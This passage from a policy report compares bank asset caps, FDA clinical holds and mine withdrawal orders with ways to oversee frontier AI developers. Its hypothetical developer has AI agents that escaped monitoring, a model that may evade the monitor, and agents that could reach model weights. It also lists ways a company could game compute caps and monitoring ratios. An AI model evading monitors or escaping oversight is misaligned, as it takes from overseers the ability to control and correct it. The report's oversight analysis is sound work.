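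The conditions for lifting TD's cap are also stricter. The cap lasts until TD has complied with the whole order and the OCC has ended the order, and the corrections must have worked for long enough to show that they will last. But a senior OCC official can suspend the cap temporarily in unusual circumstances, a provision that would have helped Wells Fargo in 2020.

TD has done well enough since then. In August 2026, Place's *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* reported that quarterly profits in TD's US division were growing rapidly and that the bank planned to open 100 new branches. The restriction never covered the whole group, and Banking Dive noted that units such as TD Securities could still expand.

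### Whether the caps changed behaviour

Wells Fargo did a great deal of work while the cap was in force. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision in his *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination* (2025). His view carries some weight because President Biden appointed him and he had no obvious wish to favour the bank in 2025. Still, the agency that imposed the cap also judged whether the bank had reformed.

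No one can say how much of the reform came from the cap, because over the same years the bank also got a new chief executive, paid about $5 billion in penalties and redress, and worked through 11 other enforcement actions. Most of the 12 actions ended after President Trump's second term began, so some people wonder whether the bank improved or regulators became more lenient. In September 2024, while the cap was still in place, the OCC found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering.

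A smaller case provides better evidence. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in a crisis. Regulators barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units, and within months it submitted a version that passed. Unlike the 2018 order, this case involved a narrow task and a bank that knew what would pass.

Other banks seem to have noticed the effect of asset caps. In October 2024, Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether her bank was under a secret asset cap, and the shares fell 5% before she denied it. Fines do not frighten shareholders in quite the same way, but a fall in the share price does not prove that a bank's controls have improved.

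The cap also had side effects. It limited the size of Wells Fargo's balance sheet but not its riskiness, so the bank could replace safe assets with riskier ones. Its ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets rose slightly during 2018, from 64.6% to 65.8%, while the ratios at other large banks were falling, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, told Muccigrosso that Wells Fargo lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of it, and that many of these went to regional banks. A cap on one AI developer would probably also send customers and researchers to its rivals, including any with worse safeguards.

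Karen Petrou, a banking analyst, thinks the length of the cap reflects badly on the Federal Reserve. She argued in Campbell's *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn't clear why* that supervisors should have raised the penalty if the bank was failing, and lifted the cap if it had done the work. She added that regulators have a reason to keep orders in place too long, because they take the blame for any scandal after they lift one. That seems right, and the incentive would be stronger for an official deciding whether it was safe to lift restrictions on an AI developer.

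### Prompt corrective action

In 1991, Congress required regulators to impose certain restrictions on a bank when its capital falls below fixed levels. This rule, called prompt corrective action, is now in 12 U.S.C. 1831o. Congress was responding to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let failing institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost still more money.

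Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts. The leverage ratio divides core capital by total assets. The total risk-based ratio counts a wider range of capital and gives safe assets less weight. There are two further risk-based ratios, and a bank's worst result decides its category. Under the rules that took effect in 2015, the main levels are:

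| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days. The law limits its growth, and it needs approval for acquisitions and branches. |
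| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | The regulator must take further steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers. Senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises. |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | The regulator must generally have the bank taken over within 90 days |

Suppose that a bank has $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in capital, all of it tangible equity, and that only the leverage ratio matters until the last step. As borrowers default, every dollar of recorded loss comes off both assets and capital:

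| Losses recorded so far | Assets | Capital | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000m | $60m | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| $15m | $985m | $45m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| $23m | $977m | $37m | 3.8% | Undercapitalised |
| $33m | $967m | $27m | 2.8% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $42m | $958m | $18m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

In theory, the regulator closes the bank while it still has $18 million of its owners' money, and the deposit insurance fund loses nothing.

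The weakness is that a bank's category depends on its recorded capital. If the bank's loans are worth $50 million less than its books show, it has $10 million of capital against $950 million of assets, a ratio of about 1%. But it still reports 6% and stays in the top category until its accountants write the loans down.

This happened on a large scale after 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after entering the process because of falling capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to bank size, the losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process. The agencies' inspectors general reached a similar view that year. Examiners had usually seen the underlying problems, such as reckless lending and weak management, before capital fell. When Silicon Valley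 Bank failed in 2023, its last reported figures still placed it in the top capital category.

The inspectors general also found that regulators had rarely used notices of deficiency, the plan-or-order procedure for weak controls. Legislators who copy this procedure for AI should not assume that an agency will use it.

Fixed triggers are still useful because they stop a regulator from waiting indefinitely and let a bank see a restriction coming and raise capital to avoid it. However, they depend on a number that changes before the damage is done, and a bank's capital often doesn't fall until afterwards.

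### A cap for an AI developer

Three quantities at a frontier developer look measurable enough to cap. The number of users is the easiest to count, but limiting it would not restrict internal deployment, and one business customer may serve a million people. Training compute, the total arithmetic in a training run, is harder for a company to hide, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount. The compute that AI agents use for AI research is the hardest of the three to define, but capping it would most directly address the worry that a company will build successor models faster than anyone can check them. A bill in California would hold such a cap in reserve.

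The fictional developer whose agents escaped monitoring has 100,000 research chips, which provide about 218 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. In the quarter before the order, agents and the experiments they started used 40 million of those chip-hours. The company has missed its deadline for monitoring every session, so the agency caps this use at 40 million chip-hours a quarter until the company passes the test for closing the finding.

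Copying the Wells Fargo formula would be a mistake. If the limit applied to the average of two quarters, the company could use 10 million chip-hours in one quarter and 70 million in the next, which might be enough for the project that worried the inspector. The formula could also leave the company unrestricted for almost five months before the first test. A weekly limit of about 3.1 million chip-hours, starting the week after the order, would deal with both problems.

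The company would have other ways round it:

- It could buy faster chips. If each new chip did three times the work, 40 million chip-hours would become worth 120 million of the old ones. The agency should therefore convert all use to a reference chip.
- It could rent chips elsewhere or move the work to a sister company, so the cap has to cover the whole corporate group and its cloud contracts.
- It could have an engineer click "approve" on each experiment and call the work human-led. The order should count any experiment that an agent designed or started, whoever approved it. Even then there would be arguments, because people and agents often design experiments together.
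- It could improve its agents. If the same compute bought twice as much research every six months, the company would be doing four times as much after a year without breaking the cap. A reduction of 7% a year, as in the TD order, would barely slow that down.

The last of these is the most serious because the company would be doing it anyway. An agency could offset it by halving the cap every six months, but it would first need a reliable measure of how productive the agents were. Without one, this sort of cap works better for holding things steady for a few months than as a lasting limit.

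The inspector, not the company, should check the numbers. The software that assigns jobs to chips records each job, and the inspector can compare the total with the data centre's electricity use, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. That would expose large hidden jobs but not mislabelled ones. To find mislabelled jobs, the inspector could read a random sample of those the company calls human-led. If 5% of them were the agents' work, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job.

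The cap should end when the company passes a test that both sides understood at the start. To prevent another seven-year wait, the agency could have 30 days after the company reports success to accept the evidence or explain in writing what is missing.

A legislature could also borrow from prompt corrective action and make the restriction automatic, for instance whenever the monitored share of agent sessions fell below 99%. The fictional developer, with 2,000 unmonitored sessions out of 40,000, would be at 95%. But it could run another 360,000 trivial sessions, monitor all of them, and report 99.5% without fixing anything. A better trigger would be the number of unmonitored sessions in which an agent could reach the model weights or training code, because adding harmless sessions wouldn't reduce it. The developer had 150 such sessions.

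## Delaying a release: FDA clinical holds and the effect of silence

Bank regulators restrict banks that are already in business, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act earlier, while a company is still testing a product. In May 2026 the White House was considering an FDA-style review of frontier models before release, as Settra reported in *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026). The clinical hold, an FDA order that a drug trial may not start or may not continue, is a closer model for an AI inspector than drug approval, the decision on whether a company may sell a drug. People who compare AI with medicines usually have approval in mind.

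### From application to hold

Before giving a new drug to people, the trial's sponsor (the party responsible for it, usually a company) must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the animal tests and the planned trial. The rules are in 21 CFR 312. If the FDA does not impose a hold within 30 days of receiving the application, the trial may begin without signed approval from the agency.

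For a Phase 1 trial, which usually tests a drug's safety in a small number of people, the FDA can impose a hold on any of five grounds:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running it are not qualified to do so.
- The brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks.
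- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or to a future child.

For the larger Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether the drug works, the FDA can also object that the design clearly cannot meet the trial's stated objectives.

Of the grounds for a clinical hold, missing information would be the most useful to copy for AI. An official can impose a hold on that ground without first proving danger, just as a bank regulator can issue a temporary order when a bank's books are incomplete.

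Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold. *SOPP 8201* (2026), the staff procedure at the FDA centre that handles vaccines and gene therapies, sets out how staff do this within 30 days. Reviewers aim to send their questions by day 21. They give their recommendation to the director of the clinical division at least two business days before the deadline, and the director decides. If day 30 falls on a weekend, staff must contact the sponsor on the Friday before, because by Monday the trial could have started.

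The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone, with a brief explanation. It must give the sponsor written reasons within 30 days, and at this centre the letter also lists the steps the sponsor should take.

A division director is a fairly senior scientific manager but ranks well below the head of the agency. Cancelling an application is harder than pausing it, because the FDA must normally propose the cancellation, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and offer a hearing. If people are in immediate and substantial danger, the director of a whole FDA centre can cancel the application at once and offer the hearing afterwards. An AI agency could divide its powers in the same way, so that an official close to the evidence could pause a release but only someone more senior could ban it.

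### From hold to release

A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial or part of one. When the FDA suspends an ongoing trial, no new patients may join, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

A hold has no expiry date. To end it, the sponsor must correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response and asked in writing for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to lift it or explain why not. Congress imposed that deadline in 1997, and the FDA then amended its rules to match. The deadline's protection for sponsors is weakened because the FDA decides whether a response is complete, and the 30 days do not start until it is.

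If the FDA misses its deadline, the trial remains stopped. The sponsor can ask the agency to reconsider the hold but must wait for permission to resume. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

The FDA's silence therefore lets a trial begin if no one has identified a problem, but keeps the trial stopped once an official has identified one.

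### Rates, reasons and durations

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. The most common reasons for the holds concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacturing, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicity. Because the applications were new, reviewers were mostly acting on gaps in documents rather than injuries to patients in the proposed trials.

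The rate of clinical holds can change a great deal under the same rules. At the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, it fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 22%, then 13%, then 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The official, Christopher Joneckis, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures and better staff training. His explanation is plausible, since a sponsor who learns of a problem before applying can fix it first. But reviewers may also have become more lenient, and we can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

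Across the whole FDA, clinical holds averaged 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The drug centre alone imposed 380 in fiscal year 2022, its most in 12 years, but holds on gene and cell therapies fell to 70 in calendar year 2022, less than half the 2018 number (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*).

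Good figures on how long holds last are scarce. According to research covered by CGTLive (2024), only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds, and they do so to shareholders. An AI agency could easily do better by publishing the start date, end date and general reason for every delay it orders.

### A year-long hold on a gene therapy

In December 2021, the FDA imposed a partial hold on trials of lovo-cel, bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease. The company was already investigating persistent anaemia in an adolescent after treatment. The hold applied only to patients under 18, so bluebird could continue treating adults. The FDA lifted the hold a year later and approved the therapy in December 2023 for patients aged 12 and over. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* lists the hold among the notable ones of the period.

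The FDA has 30 days to answer each complete response, so bluebird probably spent most of that year investigating the case and preparing its responses. A full hold would also have stopped the adult trials and might have delayed the approval.

Sometimes a sponsor has to run new studies to get a hold lifted. In October 2026, the FDA lifted its hold on ARD-101, Aardvark Therapeutics' drug for the genetic disorder Prader-Willi syndrome, after studies of its effects on the heart found no events at therapeutic doses (The Biotech Times' *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026)). A partial hold can be nearly as damaging as a full one if it stops the work that matters most. A September 2026 partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug opakalim affected a trial that some analysts thought the drug needed for approval, as Alvarado reported in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's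 epilepsy drug* (2026).

### An evaluator that cannot block a release

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposed federal framework. It would require developers to have the most capable models evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI did not finish by a deadline set in law, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

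Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a mark-up of the framework for the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that the evaluation was closer to advice than to a condition for release. A developer that disagreed with a finding could release the model anyway. It might face liability later, but a lawsuit would not undo a catastrophe. The deadline weakens the requirement further, most of all when CAISI is most overloaded. A missed deadline would also leave the developer without a completed evaluation to publish.

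OpenAI's partial answer is to make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and it wants Congress to fund the agency properly. Khan also accepts that there is value in not letting a single government office decide what a company may release. But an agency with enough staff one year may not have enough the next, and a company would have less reason to lobby for its evaluator's budget if a shortage never delayed a product.

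Silence means permission under both OpenAI's deadline and the FDA's 30-day review period. But the FDA can still stop a trial at any time after that, and a Phase 1 trial exposes few people in the meantime. CAISI could not stop a release at any point, and a popular model might reach millions of people on its first day.

### What to do when the deadline passes

Suppose an evaluator can evaluate three models a month. Two usually arrive, but five arrive in one month. If silence means permission, companies release two of the five without a completed evaluation. If silence means refusal, every model is evaluated, but some companies have to wait because of the evaluator's backlog, which takes another two months to clear. An evaluator that could finish only two models a month would never clear it.

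If silence counts as refusal, officials can also block a product without giving a reason, by never finishing the review. A company can benefit from submitting its model at a busy time or answering questions slowly if silence counts as permission.

Khan suggests giving the evaluator a time-limited extension when it misses the deadline. That would help with a short backlog, but the law would still have to specify what happens when the extension runs out.

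European medicines regulators take another approach and stop the clock during a review, typically while the company answers questions. For the gene, cell and tissue therapies in *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines*, the median stop lasted 164 days and the longest 1,351. For AI, the clock should stop only while the evaluator is waiting for something from the developer, such as access to the model or a missing test result. Otherwise an understaffed agency could use the stops to hide its own delays.

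The right default probably depends on the model. For a small update to a model already on sale, the agency's silence should mean permission, as long as it can still act later. Silence should mean refusal if the developer's own tests show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, or if an evaluator has found a serious problem that remains unresolved. It should also mean refusal for a highly capable model whose weights the company plans to publish, because no later order could recall the copies. In all these cases, one named official could extend the review once, for perhaps 14 days, by giving written reasons.

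### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stronger one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release. He compared this to aircraft regulation and wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

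The detailed proposal that accompanied the essay is more cautious. Anthropic (2026) offered legislators a range of ways to "block or deter" dangerous models and suggested they could begin with a lighter version. An agency could act if a developer had not completed a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

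One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it would have to rely on the findings of the developer or the outside evaluator. Another would make the agency go to court for every remedy. In an emergency, a temporary restriction could take effect before a court ruled, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, so silence from the court would favour the company.

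Anthropic's proposal sets no fixed waiting period for the agency to review a finished model, so a company could release one before officials had looked at it. OpenAI's framework lets the developer go ahead if the government's evaluator runs out of time, but under Anthropic's proposal, failure to complete a required evaluation is grounds for the agency to act. This gives the developer a reason to make sure the evaluator finishes, though it could also tempt a company to choose a quick and undemanding one. Anthropic recognises this risk and suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases.

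### A partial hold on training

Both proposals concern deployment, so neither would let the government pause a training run. Clinical holds suggest how a narrower pause might work, because a drug trial, like a training run, happens before the product goes on sale. An agency could order three kinds of partial hold:

| Partial hold | Comparable limit on a drug trial | What the developer may still do |
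|---|---|---|
| No further scaling | No higher doses | Test and repair the latest checkpoint, but not train it with more computing power |
| No internal use | No new patients | Test the model in isolation, but not give it real work |
| No new tools for agents | No combination with other drugs | Let agents keep the tools they have, but not add internet access or the ability to change training code |

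The fictional developer with 2,000 unmonitored agent sessions could receive the third kind while it repaired its monitoring. Its engineers could keep training the next model, and its agents could keep doing work that the monitor covered. If the inspector then found that the newest model was evading the monitor, the agency could add a hold on using that model internally.

The FDA's exception for patients who need to stay on a drug would also be useful. If the developer relied on the model to detect intruders in its network, switching it off suddenly could make the developer less safe. The order could let that one use continue until the developer had a replacement.

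### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

The FDA learns about a trial because the sponsor has to apply, and it then has 30 days to object. An AI agency would have no such period unless developers had a similar duty to apply before training. Legislators could require a developer to file a plan before any run above a certain size. Companies need to arrange thousands of chips in advance, and the wait could overlap with that preparation, so it need not leave many chips idle. Changes during the run are harder to handle because engineers make them constantly. The agency could require a new filing only for changes on a short list, such as a large increase in computing power or giving the model access to its own training code.

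A training run also has no trial subjects. Most grounds for a clinical hold exist to protect identifiable people who have agreed to take a drug, and it is less clear whom a partly trained model endangers. But if a model escaped or helped someone carry out an attack, the victims would never have agreed to take part. That strengthens the case for a power to intervene, although it makes the risk harder to estimate. The missing-information ground would help, because the agency could ask for complete logs and test results without first predicting who might be hurt.

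Drug trials have agreed endpoints, such as how many patients are alive after a year. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or the extent to which AI is speeding up its own development. Without such measures, an agency could not sensibly hold a training run until the developer proved the model "safe". It could instead ask the developer to write down, before the run, which results would make it stop, much as a trial plan can include rules for stopping early. The agency would need authority to reject a weak plan, or companies would choose results they never expected to see. Even then, the tests might miss a serious danger.

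The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer. A patent may protect a drug company's product from competitors during a hold, but an AI developer's lead could disappear in a few months. An order to halt may also fail to stop the same work elsewhere. When the FDA imposed a partial hold on PepGen's trial of a muscle disease treatment, the trial continued abroad and doctors there raised the dose, according to BioSpace's *PepGen's Mid-Stage Myotonic Dystrophy Study Hit With 'Surprise' Pause*. A dangerous model trained abroad could harm people anywhere, while a dangerous drug trial mainly endangers the patients who join it.

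Applying the same rules to every domestic developer would answer part of this objection, and an agreement between governments could answer more. Until such an agreement exists, an agency should weigh the danger it has found against the chance that a less careful developer will take the lead. That favours short, partial holds in most cases. A three-week ban on new tools for agents would delay the fictional developer far less than a three-week halt to training, and it might be long enough to connect the stray research tool to the monitor.

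## Who may stop work on the spot: mine inspectors and workplace inspectors compared

A mine inspector who finds explosive gas in a coal mine may have only minutes to act, so Congress lets the inspector clear the area without asking anyone's permission. A workplace inspector who finds the same gas on a building site can warn people and recommend going to court, but cannot order anyone to leave. Both work for the US Department of Labor, the mine inspector at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) and the workplace inspector at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees most other private workplaces.

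### A mine inspector's powers

The Mine Act of 1977 lets inspectors issue withdrawal orders, which require a mine's operator to take people out of an area and keep them out. Section 107(a) covers imminent danger, meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed. The inspector decides how far the danger extends and orders everyone out of that area except the people needed to deal with the danger and a few others, such as officials. The order must be written and signed, must describe the danger and the area in detail, and lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

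Inspectors can also clear an area without finding an imminent danger:

| Section | What permits the order | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 104(b) | The company missed the deadline for correcting a violation, and the inspector sees no reason to extend it | The company corrects the violation |
| 104(d) | Within 90 days of a serious violation caused by an "unwarrantable failure", roughly carelessness of an aggravated kind, the inspector finds another such failure | The company corrects the violation, but similar ones bring new orders until an inspection finds none |
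| 103(k) | An accident has happened and the inspector is present | The inspector or the agency lifts it; the company also needs approval for its plan to return the area to normal |

The 104(b) order is the easiest to justify, because the inspector only has to show that the company had a deadline and missed it. The 104(d) order is for a company that keeps making the same sort of mistake. Its minimum penalties are $2,000 or $4,000, depending on how far the sequence has gone, so lost production usually matters far more than the fine.

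Section 107(b) sets out a slower procedure for conditions that existing technology cannot fix and that may become an imminent danger if mining continues. The inspector gives notice, but the Secretary of Labor investigates, offers a public hearing and decides. An AI law could include a similar procedure, since developers sometimes discover behaviour in a model that nobody knows how to remove.

Miners might resent an inspector who cost them a day's wages, so section 111 makes the company pay them. Miners on shift receive their normal pay for the rest of the shift, and those on the next shift receive up to four hours' pay (OpenJurist, *Entitlement of miners to full compensation*). The company owes this money even if it later gets the order overturned. If it defies the order and keeps people working, it owes them double their regular pay.

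In a 1987 case, a company withdrew its miners because of rising gas, and MSHA issued an order the next morning. Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket WEST 86-199-C* records that the judge awarded the miners compensation even though they had left before the order. A ruling against them would have given miners a reason to stay underground until an official told them to leave.

### Review of the inspector's judgement

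A company has 30 days to challenge an imminent-danger order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of MSHA. The commission must hear the case quickly, but neither it nor a court can suspend the order in the meantime. The commission can, however, grant temporary relief from section 104 orders after a hearing.

The commission generally upholds an inspector's imminent-danger finding unless the inspector abused their discretion, but it does overturn some. Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R* describes a 1991 case about poor visibility at a Utah Power & Light site. A judge had upheld the order, but the commission cancelled it because such an order requires an impending threat, not just a serious hazard that might hurt someone later.

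The same year, the commission agreed with a judge that methane above 1.5% in a Colorado mine was not an imminent danger, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-238-R*. Methane explodes at concentrations of about 5% to 15%. Experienced inspectors with gas meters can disagree with judges about what is imminent, so AI inspectors, whose measurements are much vaguer, will too.

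### A workplace inspector's warning

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, or OSH Act, defines imminent danger in nearly the same way but gives the power to stop work to federal courts. Under section 13, reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, an inspector who finds such a danger must immediately alert the affected workers and their employer, and must tell them that the inspector is recommending that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order.

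If the Secretary agrees, government lawyers petition a federal district court. The judge can issue an order before the employer is notified, but that order lasts no more than five days. The judge can let people stay to remove the danger or to shut down a continuous industrial process safely. A similar exception would let an AI developer save a checkpoint before stopping a run.

If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to go to court, a worker who may be injured as a result can sue to make the Secretary do so. Suing is a slow way to clear a building, because the worker must win one court ruling to make the Secretary seek a second. The right to sue is more useful as a threat against a Secretary inclined to ignore an inspector's recommendation.

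The warning itself puts some pressure on employers. Workers who know about the danger can leave, although they may worry about their jobs. An employer who ignores the warning will find that decision hard to defend if somebody dies. Most employers therefore fix the danger or move people away from it, and OSHA seldom has to ask for an injunction.

### The same gas leak under both laws

Suppose a ventilation fan fails in a coal mine, and another fails in a sewer tunnel under construction, which OSHA oversees. In both places, methane reaches 4% and keeps rising while the electrical equipment is still on, and the employer insists that the inspector's meter is wrong. The times below are invented, and the court in this example moves quickly.

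| Time | Coal mine | Sewer tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The inspector orders everyone out of the affected area | The inspector warns the crew and the contractor, and tells them she is recommending court action |
| 10:20 | The last miner leaves, although the manager still disputes the reading | Half the crew leaves; the contractor persuades the rest to stay |
| 11:00 | The inspector hands over the written order while a repair crew works on the fan | The inspector's office contacts government lawyers, who start drafting a petition |
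| 16:00 | The methane has cleared, and the inspector ends the order | The lawyers file the petition with the inspector's sworn statement |
| 18:00 | The evening shift is at work | A judge orders the tunnel cleared for up to five days |
| Later | The company has 30 days to challenge the order | The contractor gets a hearing on whether the order should continue |

The miners face the danger for 20 minutes after the inspector finds it, while some of the tunnel workers face it for eight hours. The difference between the two laws matters when an employer refuses to cooperate, because if both employers had believed the inspector, everyone could have been out by 10:20.

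If the meter really is faulty, the mine needlessly loses six hours of production and still has to pay its miners, while the contractor can keep working until a judge has looked at the evidence.

### Why Congress chose differently

Congress expanded mine inspectors' powers after decades of disasters. From 1941, federal inspectors could enter coal mines and report what they found, but they could not enforce anything. METR's staff at Anthropic are in much the same position today. In December 1951, an explosion killed 119 men at a mine in West Frankfort, Illinois, and the following year Congress gave inspectors the power to order miners out of a mine in imminent danger.

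An early Senate version of the OSH Act would have let Labor Department officials close a dangerous workplace without first going to court. Employers objected, and Congress dropped the provision in the final compromise.

Mine inspectors also tend to know their workplaces better than OSHA inspectors do. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and to visit the gassiest ones at least once every five working days. The United States has about 12,000 mines but millions of other workplaces, most of which OSHA inspectors rarely or never visit. An on-site AI inspector would be much more like a mine inspector, and would probably know the developer better than a mine inspector knows any one mine.

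Mine inspectors use their authority often. MSHA's *Information Alert* counted 43,819 violations in roughly the six months to April 2025. Inspectors classed 8,240 of them as "significant and substantial", meaning reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. Most violations lead to a citation and a deadline for fixing the problem, but a mine with a bad record can receive dozens of withdrawal orders in a year.

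### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. A small methane ignition probably set off coal dust, which carried the blast through the mine.

Inspectors had visited the mine often. MSHA's *Mine Citation/Order* (2009), dated 15 April, records that the mine had no up-to-date proof that a safety check had been done before the day shift. Inspectors had now cited this problem eleven times since 1 January. In all of 2009, they issued 48 withdrawal orders at the mine for serious violations that Massey knew about or should have known about.

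Each order kept people out of an area until Massey fixed the violation there. Mining then resumed, and inspectors later found similar violations. The orders worked as the law intended, but they did not make the company run a safer mine.

Congress had tried to solve this problem in 1977, after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors the year before. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), Scotia's operator would correct its violations and then let the same ones recur. Congress responded with section 104(e), the "pattern of violations" sanction. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a pattern of serious violations, inspectors issue a withdrawal order if they find another serious violation within 90 days, and they issue one for each serious violation they find after that. The orders stop only when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious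 violations.

An individual inspector cannot start this process, because the agency decides whether to issue the notice. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found that MSHA took almost 13 years to write the necessary rules. The rules added two restrictions that Congress had not required. MSHA could count only final citations, and it had to warn a mine and give it time to improve before issuing a notice.

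For the next 17 years, no mine received a notice. MSHA introduced a computerised screening system in 2007, and by 2009 it had produced these results:

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| Met the screening criteria | 89 |
| Received a warning letter | 68 |
| District managers recommended a notice after the warning period | 9 |
| MSHA enforced the sanction | 0 |

Of the 21 mines that met the criteria but received no letter, ten were left out because senior officials had limited how many mines their districts could select. The officials were worried about the staff time needed to monitor more. In one round, the limit was one mine for each field office and three for each district. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but dropped it after the review commission changed some of the citations behind it.

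The rule about final citations also gave companies a reason to contest every citation. About 1,000 cases were waiting for the commission at the end of 2005, and 10,730 were waiting by the time MSHA changed the rule. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee published a list of 32 coal operations that avoided a warning letter in one screening only because they were still contesting citations.

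Upper Big Branch, by contrast, avoided a warning letter because the screening program failed to count eight of the mine's orders, according to the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010). Without that error, the mine would very likely have received one in October 2009.

Solis said that the error had no effect on the disaster. After a warning, Massey would have had 90 days to cut its serious violations by 30%, and it cut them by nearly 65% between October and December without one. She was probably right that the mine would have escaped the sanction, but it exploded about three months later, so passing the test did not show that it was safe. Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reported that the mine had also met the criteria in 2007 and escaped by reducing its violations. A warning in 2009 would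 have brought closer attention from inspectors, which might have helped even if the sanction never followed.

The power to clear an area helps only if the inspector notices the danger. WGBH's *Mine safety agency reports failures before deadly explosion* (2012) described an internal MSHA review which found that inspectors at the Upper Big Branch mine had missed dangerous accumulations of coal dust and had failed to test whether the company was spreading enough crushed rock to stop the dust from exploding. MSHA had also lost its recommendations from a large methane leak at the mine in 2004, so newer managers never saw them. The review concluded that the inspectors' actions did not cause the explosion. It linked their failures to budget cuts, inexperience and management turnover, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*.

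### The 2013 rule and its results

In 2013, MSHA dropped both restrictions it had imposed on itself. It now counts citations as soon as inspectors issue them, and mines check their own standing online instead of waiting for a warning letter.

Mining companies argued that the letters had worked. Among mines that stayed open, 94% had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30% after receiving one. MSHA replied that the improvement often did not last, since 13 of the 62 operators that received letters worsened enough within about two years to warrant another. The companies also objected to being sanctioned without a prior hearing, a constitutional question that arises with any summary order. MSHA answered that a company could ask the commission for temporary relief and have its request reviewed within 72 hours.

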